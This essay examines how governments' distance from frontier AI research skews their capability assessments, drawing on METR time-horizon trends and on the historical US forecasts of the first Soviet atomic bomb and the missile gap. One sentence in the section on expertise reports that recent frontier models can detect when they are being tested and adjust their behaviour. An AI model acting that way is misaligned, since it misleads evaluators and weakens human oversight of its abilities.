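# How distance from the research frontier distorts government assessments of AI capabilities

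## What it means for a government to be far from AI research

Governments assess what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do to decide which threats to prepare for, which products to allow and where to spend public money. The strongest systems come from a handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and officials mostly have to judge them from outside. The research frontier is the most capable AI systems and methods at a given time, including those that no company has released. A public body is distant from it when it cannot use those systems, lacks people who understand them, cannot test them properly or learns about them late. Any distant observer will make mistakes, but it is disputed whether governments' mistakes tend in one direction or fall on both sides of the truth. The direction matters because a government that knew its assessments ran low could correct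 for it, but if its errors went both ways it could only leave itself more margin.

### Inside the companies

Public bodies led the development of some earlier strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and the early internet at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Private firms have led in AI since the rise of deep learning, as *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, points out. The report estimates that the United States houses about 74 percent of the world's computing power for AI and that almost 94 percent of that is privately owned, so roughly 70 percent of the world total is both in the United States and in private hands.

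AI companies usually spend months testing a new model for safety, measuring its abilities and refining it before they release it to the public. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains that they also have a commercial motive for holding it back, because a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers is worth most to a company while its rivals lack it. Internal use has since become heavy. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its researchers were running coding agents, AI systems that write and execute code on their own, throughout the day and often in several sessions at once. The company also announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Officials who judge the field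 by the products on sale are therefore assessing an earlier stage of it.

Several kinds of government body try to assess AI systems. Intelligence agencies, such as the CIA or the code-breaking National Security Agency (NSA), piece together fragments of information using methods that come from watching foreign powers. Evaluation institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), employ technical staff who test models themselves. Another such institute is the US Commerce Department's testing centre, known as CAISI until the department renamed it CAISSI in 2026. According to AI Frontiers, in August 2025 the centre was testing models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Commission under the EU's AI Act, have legal powers that the institutes mostly lack, but they work largely from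 evidence that the firms submit.

### Four kinds of distance and one other obstacle

Lack of access is the plainest kind of distance. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and did not plan to release it for months. An official could read the announcement but could not query the model. Outsiders who are given access may be unable to share what they saw. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

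Access is of limited use without expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from criminal sentencing tools to the frontier companies' voluntary commitments, on the premise that an overseer must be able to evaluate what it oversees. FDA reviewers can mostly evaluate the medical devices that use AI. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 of them, most of them narrow systems for radiology and none of them generative. Recent frontier models, by contrast, can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a reviewer without specialist knowledge may take a misleading score at face value. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost concedes that six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions.

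A government body can understand models well and still lack the money or practical skill to test them. Testing requires elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, and poor elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is. Britain's AISI has found that scores also depend on the token budget, which is how much text a model may read and write during a task. Comparing models with people is expensive too. METR uses skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One attempt at a 27-hour task would take one of them more than three working days.

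Delay can cause assessors to fail even when they have everything else they need. On 18 August 1953, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement agreed among them, warning that the Soviet Union might test a thermonuclear weapon at any time. The test had taken place six days earlier. Smith, who helped write such papers for the CIA, describes this from the estimators' side in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an essay written around 1969.

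Decision-makers may also disregard an assessment that is right, and moving assessors closer to the frontier would not prevent that. Smith observed that senior readers pay little attention to qualifications. The agencies' estimate of 19 September 1962 discussed at some length the possibility that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later recalled it as advice "without reservation" that this would not happen. The estimate's doubts, which proved correct, had been lost. Smith did not blame only the reader, since the drafting was laboured and the paper as a whole left the impression that the missiles were unlikely.

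### What a delay costs

Delay is the easiest of the four kinds of distance to quantify. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the best models of the time had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

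If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a view that is *d* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(*d/T*). For a six-month delay at the new rate, the factor is 2^1.67, or about 3.2.

| Age of the view | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times too low | 1.3 times too low |
| 6 months | 3.2 times too low | 1.8 times too low |
| 12 months | 10 times too low | 3.3 times too low |

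In November 2025, Egan and colleagues told American policymakers that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes. A year later METR reported 27 hours, so a reader still relying on the earlier figure would have had an estimate about twelve times too low. This closely matches the table, but partly by luck, because METR had changed its tasks in between.

The calculation assumes that growth is steady over the whole delay. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no sign of it yet. The calculation also assumes that late assessors treat the last figure they saw as current. Assessors who knew the figure's date and the growth trend could extrapolate from it and avoid a systematic underestimate. Finally, the calculation uses the horizons of released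 models, so it leaves out any further lead the companies hold in private.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The delay calculation uses only the doubling time, so it holds up fairly well. A 10 percent change would turn the twelve-month factor of ten into something between eight and thirteen. However, "ten times too low" refers to task length rather than difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,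 although both are tenfold gains.

A larger objection is that tasks of this sort overstate the models' abilities. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, and most paid work is neither. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80 percent success rate, and found the extrapolated ones 33 and 41 times longer. The internal figures were also growing more slowly. As an indication of the pace, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Models' judgement also lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated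 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to borderline. An official with an old horizon figure will underestimate what models can do on well-defined tasks, but one who reads the latest figure as a forecast of office work may overestimate them by an even larger margin.

### How to score an estimate

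When an estimate contains a date or a quantity, the scorer simply subtracts the outcome from the forecast and keeps the sign, which shows the direction of the error. For a probability, a common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Squaring removes the sign, so detecting systematic error also requires the average of the unsquared differences.

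A single missed forecast is almost no evidence that a forecaster tends to err in one direction. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 60 percent chance will look wrong four times in ten. Three misses on the same side are weak evidence too, because if errors are equally likely to be high or low, three in a row will agree one time in four. Some of the forecasts of Soviet weapons that Smith lists show how mixed a record can be. Two of them overestimated Soviet progress. American estimators expected jet medium bombers in 1952, but they appeared in 1954, and a first anti-missile system expected between 1963 and 1966 began operating in 1968. A third forecast, from October 1953, was too low. The estimators thought that a surface-to-air missile of native design could be ready by 1955, but the first Soviet surface-to-air missiles had already become operational in 1953. Whether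 this counts as a miss is arguable, because those missiles followed a German design.

How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on when it is scored. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that measurement was very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative. In November METR measured 27 hours on changed tasks, close to the original median. Cotra had meanwhile joined METR, which is about as near to the measurements as someone outside the AI companies can get.

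Many estimates can never be checked. Smith once tried to calculate how often the National Intelligence Estimates were right, but gave up. By his count, there were some 1,200 to 1,500 papers containing at least 25,000 judgements. Most of the judgements were so easy that a 95 percent success rate would not have been impressive. Others predicted what would follow if the United States took some step that it never took. A warning may also prompt action that prevents the event, leaving no way to tell whether the warning was sound. AI assessments often have this problem. If officials conclude that a model would help attackers unless its maker restricts it, and the maker restricts it, nobody can check the conclusion. People also remember a biased sample of estimates because, as Smith complained, an important estimate that goes wrong attracts far more comment than one that turns out right.

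### Two rival claims

Egan and colleagues argue that technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies and that the government is "playing catch-up". Companies share information voluntarily, and Egan and colleagues expect them to share less as the drawbacks of openness grow. They also think companies lack the knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage national security risks, so the government cannot leave the matter to them. They want Congress to fund CAISI as the federal centre of technical expertise and to protect whistleblowers, and they want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing fails. They warn against both basing policy on speculative fears and waiting for proof, and they do not claim that an ill-informed government always underestimates AI.

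The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, sees a danger in what those companies already tell officials. *AI's False Gods* (2025) criticises their claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It argues that companies keep announcing that AGI is close because the promise is central to their sales pitch to investors, and that the US government has accepted this promise and made itself "chief enabler" of the industry. Warnings of catastrophe also inflate the technology's reputation. People with inside knowledge of a field, such as nurses who use an AI tool on the ward, lose their standing as experts to those who build the technology. In the extreme case, a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees or share its outlook, which scholars of regulation call capture.

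Part of AI Now's case has aged badly. It described the models of 2025 as shallow and cited a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Whatever happens with AGI, marketing does not explain a rise in horizons from under an hour to 27 hours in twenty months. AI Now's complaint that closed-ended tests are a poor guide to wider usefulness has held up better, as METR's results on judgement and OpenAI's internal figures suggest. Its argument about whose expertise counts does not depend on how good the models are.

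The practical conflict is over the remedy. Egan and colleagues want companies to give the state more information, while AI Now objects to the influence companies gain by doing so. A company engineer who briefs a ministry can correct an official's year-old picture of what models can do and, in the same briefing, give the company's view of how the government should respond.

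## The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The case is useful for testing the distance argument because the forecasters named dates and the US government has since declassified much of their reasoning. An important difference from AI is that the US government was at the research frontier in the 1940s and was judging a rival behind it, whereas officials who assess AI companies are judging work that is ahead of their own.

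### The dates the analysts gave

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical office of what became the CIA, made the first formal judgement in one paragraph of a survey of Soviet weapons. Late in 1947 an interagency committee with a CIA chairman took over the work and began reporting about every six months. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) together give the whole series of judgements.

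| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a first bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | "at some time between 1950 and 1953" |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" | Not given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 ("almost certain" not before) | Not given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950, "remotely possible" | Mid-1953 |
| 1 January 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
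| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only heavy water | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The test came about 46 months before the date judged most probable and about ten months before mid-1950. Every date in the table is too late, but the reports largely repeated one another, so they are closer to one error than to eight independent ones. Further study did not improve the forecast. The range given in 1946 missed the test by only four months, and the next two years of analysis put more weight on 1953. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which shared the American view of Soviet uranium supplies, forecast a bomb by January 1951.

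### Uranium and the American timetable

American intelligence had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic research openly when the war began. Many of the analysts had come from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. They looked for a bottleneck in the Soviet project and settled on uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich Soviet ore, and an Anglo-American trust had secretly taken control of 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The shortage did slow the project. But a state can use ore with only 1 or 2 percent uranium if it is willing to process enough of it, and the Soviet Union was also emptying mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

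The analysts had evidence against their assumption. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making pure metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. The order turned out to be for 30 tons a month, at a time when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors. The order implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet reserves, which the analysts estimated at 2,200 tons, would have lasted about three years.

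Either the Soviet Union had more uranium than the surveys showed, or it had ordered far more calcium than it could use. The report of 1 June 1947 took the second view. It identified a plan for two large reactors, noted that the estimated reserves could not support it, and concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts who had worked on the problem, later called this "hubris" in the memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In the summer of 1948, new geological advice persuaded the CIA that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to President Truman on 6 July, therefore raised the number of bombs the Soviet Union might have by 1955, but still gave 1953 as the most probable date for the first.

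In the June 1947 report, the analysts also used the American project's timeline to estimate Soviet progress. They judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans reached in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb a little over 31 months later, in July 1945. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, the report's "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

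The analysts went wrong by placing the Soviet programme too far back on the American timetable and then adding years for Soviet shortages. This failure is often blamed on mirror-imaging, the assumption that another party will work as one's own side did, but that was probably not the main fault. Gordin puts the whole American effort at three and a half years. Counted from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, that gives early 1949, about six months before the actual test. Copying the American timetable would have been closer than every official estimate of the most probable date.

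Low regard for Soviet science made the extra years look reasonable. Houghton records a joke from the period that nobody needed to fear Soviet atomic bombs smuggled in suitcases, because the Soviets would first have to develop the suitcase. Scientists who had studied alongside Soviet physicists before the war disagreed. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under the Nobel laureate James Franck estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years at most, and that November the chemist Irving Langmuir told a Senate committee it would take three. Many of the scientists who gave such warnings lost their influence with the government because they also wanted international control of atomic energy.

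The analysts also did not know that Soviet intelligence had obtained detailed design information on the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the device tested in 1949 as an exact copy of that bomb. ORE believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and the CIA still held that view in 1950. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, so ignorance of the spying explains between a quarter and a half of the 46 months.

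New intelligence could make the estimated dates less accurate. By July 1949 the committee had proof that the Soviet Union was making heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor that produces plutonium. Pure graphite also slows neutrons, but the analysts had heard no rumours of Soviet supplies. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. In a cover note to the July estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department conceded that graphite "cannot however be dismissed". He also thought the estimate erred on the side of caution. Military planners used these papers, so the committee had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

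### The CIA's organisation

ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none dealt solely with the atomic bomb. The CIA moved the Nuclear Energy Group, whose specialists did follow the bomb, from ORE's Scientific Branch to the agency's secret collection arm in March 1948, and then to a new Office of Scientific Intelligence on 1 January 1949. Other departments would not share what they had, and the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, did not give the scientific staff the authority to compel them to. The agency's own collectors kept useful material from its analysts on security grounds. Willard Machle, who headed the new office, listed these complaints in a memorandum a month after the test and wrote of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence".

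As a result of this arrangement, ORE's report of 20 September again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Air Force planes had already collected debris from the test, and nearly all the experts analysing the samples had agreed that they came from an atomic explosion.

Houghton blames the break-up of the centralised atomic intelligence service that the Manhattan Project had run during the war. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues were unpersuaded in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Houghton's later book on the subject. One of them, Timothy McDonnell, points out that the wartime service could be confident about the German bomb programme only after Allied armies had reached German scientists and laboratories. No reorganisation could have provided that access in the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher argues that a centralised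 service would have spread its leader's biases more widely.

The Bitterfeld episode supports the critics. The right analysts received the calcium evidence in good time and included it in their report, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Disorganisation adequately explains the report of 20 September, but is a much weaker explanation for the predicted date of 1953.

### General Groves

General Leslie Groves underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb, despite his closeness to the research. He had run the Manhattan Project and had access to all of its secrets. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee that another country would take 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet project carried out in complete secrecy would probably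 take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". His famous twenty-year prediction comes from this last forecast, which was the longest of the three and assumed complete secrecy. As late as June 1948, he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints in August 1945.

Groves thought that Soviet scientists could master the physics in a few years and that Soviet industry would be the obstacle. In May and June 1945 he had heard from the manufacturers who built the American plants:

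- An official of the chemical company DuPont recalled an ammonia plant in Moscow where the workers let machinery "pound itself to death".
- DuPont's president said that its plutonium works at Hanford had depended on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies. He allowed the Soviet Union at least four or five years to build an equivalent from the basic plans.
- A vice president of Union Carbide said that a gas diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the rest, would take at least ten years without American knowledge and three with it.

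Most of these gloomy forecasts were for much less than twenty years. Groves also knew about the secret uranium monopoly, which gave him a reason for confidence that most outside forecasters lacked.

Houghton, in *(W)Archives* (2014), calls the prediction a classic case of mirror-imaging. The term fits Groves better than the analysts, because he assumed the Soviet Union would have to reproduce the American industrial effort. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not have to wait for a gas diffusion plant. Gordin's main explanation is that Groves judged what the Soviet economy could do in normal conditions, but Stalin did not work within them. He could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs. Groves also seems to have left espionage out of his calculation, though he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

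Gordin finds that people with more access to American secrets generally predicted a later Soviet bomb and were less accurate. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970. Physicists such as Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who estimated in 1946 that it would take five years, came closer. Gordin warns against giving such forecasters too much credit, because the industrial shortages that Groves listed slowed the Soviet project most.

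Groves's case supports the distance argument only if distance means lack of access to the programme being judged. He was at the research frontier, but like other Americans he had no access to Soviet laboratories, and his knowledge of how hard the work had been at home led him to exaggerate how long it would take abroad. Gordin sees similar difficulties in forecasts of AGI. Competing companies hold the private information, and forecasters are often vague about what they are predicting, as most were in the 1940s, when "having the bomb" could mean anything from a working reactor to a stockpile.

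### Whether the Air Force got it right

The Air Force reportedly did much better. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog post about Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, calls it "the one institution which got it right". In his own article, Gordin makes the weaker claim that the Air Force favoured short forecasts and the Navy long ones. He also gives each service a motive, since the Air Force would carry the bombs and the Navy may have feared becoming obsolete.

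The official papers show no Air Force dissent. Its intelligence staff concurred in the July 1948 memorandum to Truman, and it had a member on the committee that wrote the July 1949 estimate. *The Detection of Joe 1*, a 1966 article by Northrup and Rock in the CIA's journal, describes a briefing chart in the Air Force's detection centre on the weekend when the first trace of the test arrived. The chart gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and 1953 as the most likely. Some officers may have expected the bomb sooner, but the Air Force endorsed the same date as everyone else.

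### Detection and the CIA's defence

The Air Force has a stronger claim to credit for detecting the test. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made it responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Weather planes began carrying filter papers that trapped radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, a filter paper from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 counts a minute, above the alarm threshold of 50. All 111 earlier alerts had natural causes, but further flights brought back more than 500 radioactive samples within two weeks, and laboratory analysis pointed to a plutonium bomb. Truman announced the finding on 23 September.

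The system had only just survived. Its managers had asked for $30 million, and the Defense Department had cut that to $6 million. While the laboratories were still working on the samples, the department's research board ordered a halt to further spending, and its chairman then had to reverse the order.

On 17 October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had made an "error of a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". The error was a few months only if measured from mid-1950, which Hillenkoetter had described to Truman as "remotely possible". The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the mid-1953 date, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The forecast was also wrong as a range, because the test came about ten months before the range began.

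Hillenkoetter's second statement holds up a little better. The filters let the government learn of the bomb within weeks, from its own measurements, although the Soviet Union tried to keep the test secret. The government therefore had time to prepare an announcement and a response, but it had no warning before the test. Steury also defends ORE by arguing that it was right on the larger question of whether the Soviet Union was likely to attack the West. ORE had also admitted in 1946 that long-range projections were "at best educated guesswork", though later reports repeated the same dates in more confident terms.

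After the test, American analysts switched from underestimating the Soviet programme to overestimating it, though they had as little access to it in October 1949 as in August. In early October, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Other analysts overestimated Soviet missiles later in the 1950s.

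## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The first Soviet atomic bomb arrived sooner than the American intelligence agencies had forecast. Eight years later, they began to overestimate Soviet progress on missiles. In February 1960 they agreed that by the middle of 1961 the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry nuclear warheads to the United States, ready on launchers. The true number was four. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", but by 1961 the United States was ahead.

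### The warnings before Sputnik

Public alarm began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit was close to being able to hit an American city. Newspapers and members of Congress accused the CIA of failing to foresee the launch, and an Ohio congressman said the agency had been "asleep at the switch".

The accusation was wrong. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, list the warnings the government had received. According to a National Intelligence Estimate from December 1955, the Soviet Union could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office told the Defense Department that an all-out effort might produce one in late 1956 or early 1957. According to a second estimate, from March 1957, the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year and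 would probably try hard to be first.

The agencies did not predict the launch date. In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote to the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even for a statement of probability about the timing. On 30 September, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a report that gave the impression that no launch was imminent. The analysts also had less evidence than their success suggests. The CIA's March estimate, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, described missiles as a field in which "positive intelligence is minimal". An internal review in 1958 pointed out that the analysts had judged that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that it would.

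Ryan and Keeley wrote in the CIA's own journal, but the dated documents support their account. The public was surprised because the agency had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, and because President Eisenhower had decided not to race. In 1955 his administration chose a scientific satellite project, whose rocket was unfinished, over an Army proposal to launch a year sooner. CIA officials had warned that coming second would damage American prestige.

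### The projections

The Soviet Union had announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957. In response, the agencies moved up their expected date for the first usable missiles from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The table shows their projections from then on, drawn from the estimates themselves and from the histories collected by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, which include the number of launchers that analysts later established.

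| Date of estimate | Projected Soviet ICBM force | Differences between agencies |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, 500 two or three years after the first 10 | None on the numbers |
| August 1958 | 10 missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 | None on the numbers |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 | Army and Navy about 140, Air Force 185 |
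| August 1960 | No agreed figure | For mid-1961: Army and Navy about 50, Air Force about 200, CIA in between |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers at that time | Army and Navy "a few", State Department 75 to 125, Air Force at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time | Air Force about 50 |
| **Actual, mid-1961** | **4 launchers** | |

The estimate agreed in February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high, and every agency's estimate remained well above the actual number until June 1961. Part of the error was in the timing, since the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 35 launchers in mid-1960 and it had 38 in mid-1962. But their projection of 350 to 450 for mid-1963 was still about four to five times the actual number, 91.

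### What the Soviet Union could build

The figure of 500 missiles began as a measure of capacity. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) explained in a footnote that its numbers were chosen "arbitrarily" to show what Soviet industry could produce and deploy, and were not estimates of stockpiles. Readers could easily have missed this distinction, because CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) had defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and then said that the Soviet Union would seek one as rapidly as possible.

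US intelligence analysts predicted how many missiles the Soviet Union would build from how many it could build. Similar reasoning had worked for Sputnik, because the Soviet Union launched a satellite about as soon as it could, but it failed for missiles because the Soviet Union chose not to build most of those it could have built.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed there were about twice as many. The analysts estimated production from the factory's floor space, assumed two shifts of workers and a future second factory, and projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviet Union would need roughly that many for an attack.

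CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The last digit was always between 0 and 4, which meant the factory was making bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence dropped its bomber estimate after Sputnik but kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

Missile tests soon gave the agencies a reason to doubt the new figure. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, knew from the company's experience that an ICBM needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. He concluded that the CIA was missing some, and took his case to Dulles with Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of Eisenhower's defence policy. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found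 none. Lanphier was right about how many tests an ICBM needed, but he should have questioned the forecast rather than the test count. Convair also stood to win orders if the Soviet programme was large.

The CIA did not draw the right conclusion until 1959, and then only partly. That August, Dulles consulted a panel drawn from missile companies and the armed services. Its members had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then, but learned there had been 25. They concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

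The February 1960 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was the first attempt to say how many launchers the Soviet Union would probably have. The estimators based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they also assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for smaller successors. The SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

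### Missing evidence

CIA analysts noticed how little evidence of Soviet ICBM deployment they could find. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy ICBMs, and calculated that building a Soviet force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Activity on that scale should have left traces. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The Air Force had its own long list of suspected sites, and the group's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally ask his own service for the evidence behind it.

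American aircraft had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the missing launchers might have been there. In August 1960 the agencies gave up on a common figure. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* sets out three possible programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and the agencies chose among them. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were ignoring the negative evidence and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, but even the lowest programme, which he and the Navy preferred, had more than twice as many launchers as the Soviet Union had by mid-1963.

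### Budgets and fear

The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, chose the highest programme. More Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and more American losses to replace, and both were arguments for buying bombers and missiles. Bird and Bird conclude that the worst exaggerations came from the service that would benefit from them. Intelligence officers at the Air Force's bomber command went further than headquarters and gave briefings about missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

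The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them an interest in low figures. Kaplan says that this is why few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took their numbers seriously. Naval intelligence was also handicapped by its head, who had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. An agency could therefore come closest to the truth about missiles while relying partly on a prejudice that had already proved wrong about the bomb.

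Budget interests explain only part of the overestimate. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet Dulles favoured the programme of 400 launchers, and in February 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 140 by mid-1961. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the ICBM force more accurately, which suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error.

Memories of the 1949 surprise probably made fast Soviet progress easier to believe, but their effect is hard to separate from Sputnik's. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, blames the gap on the impression that the burst of Soviet missile and space launches from the summer of 1957 made on estimators, politicians and the public. Its drafter conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it, a distinction that suited the CIA because it had issued them.

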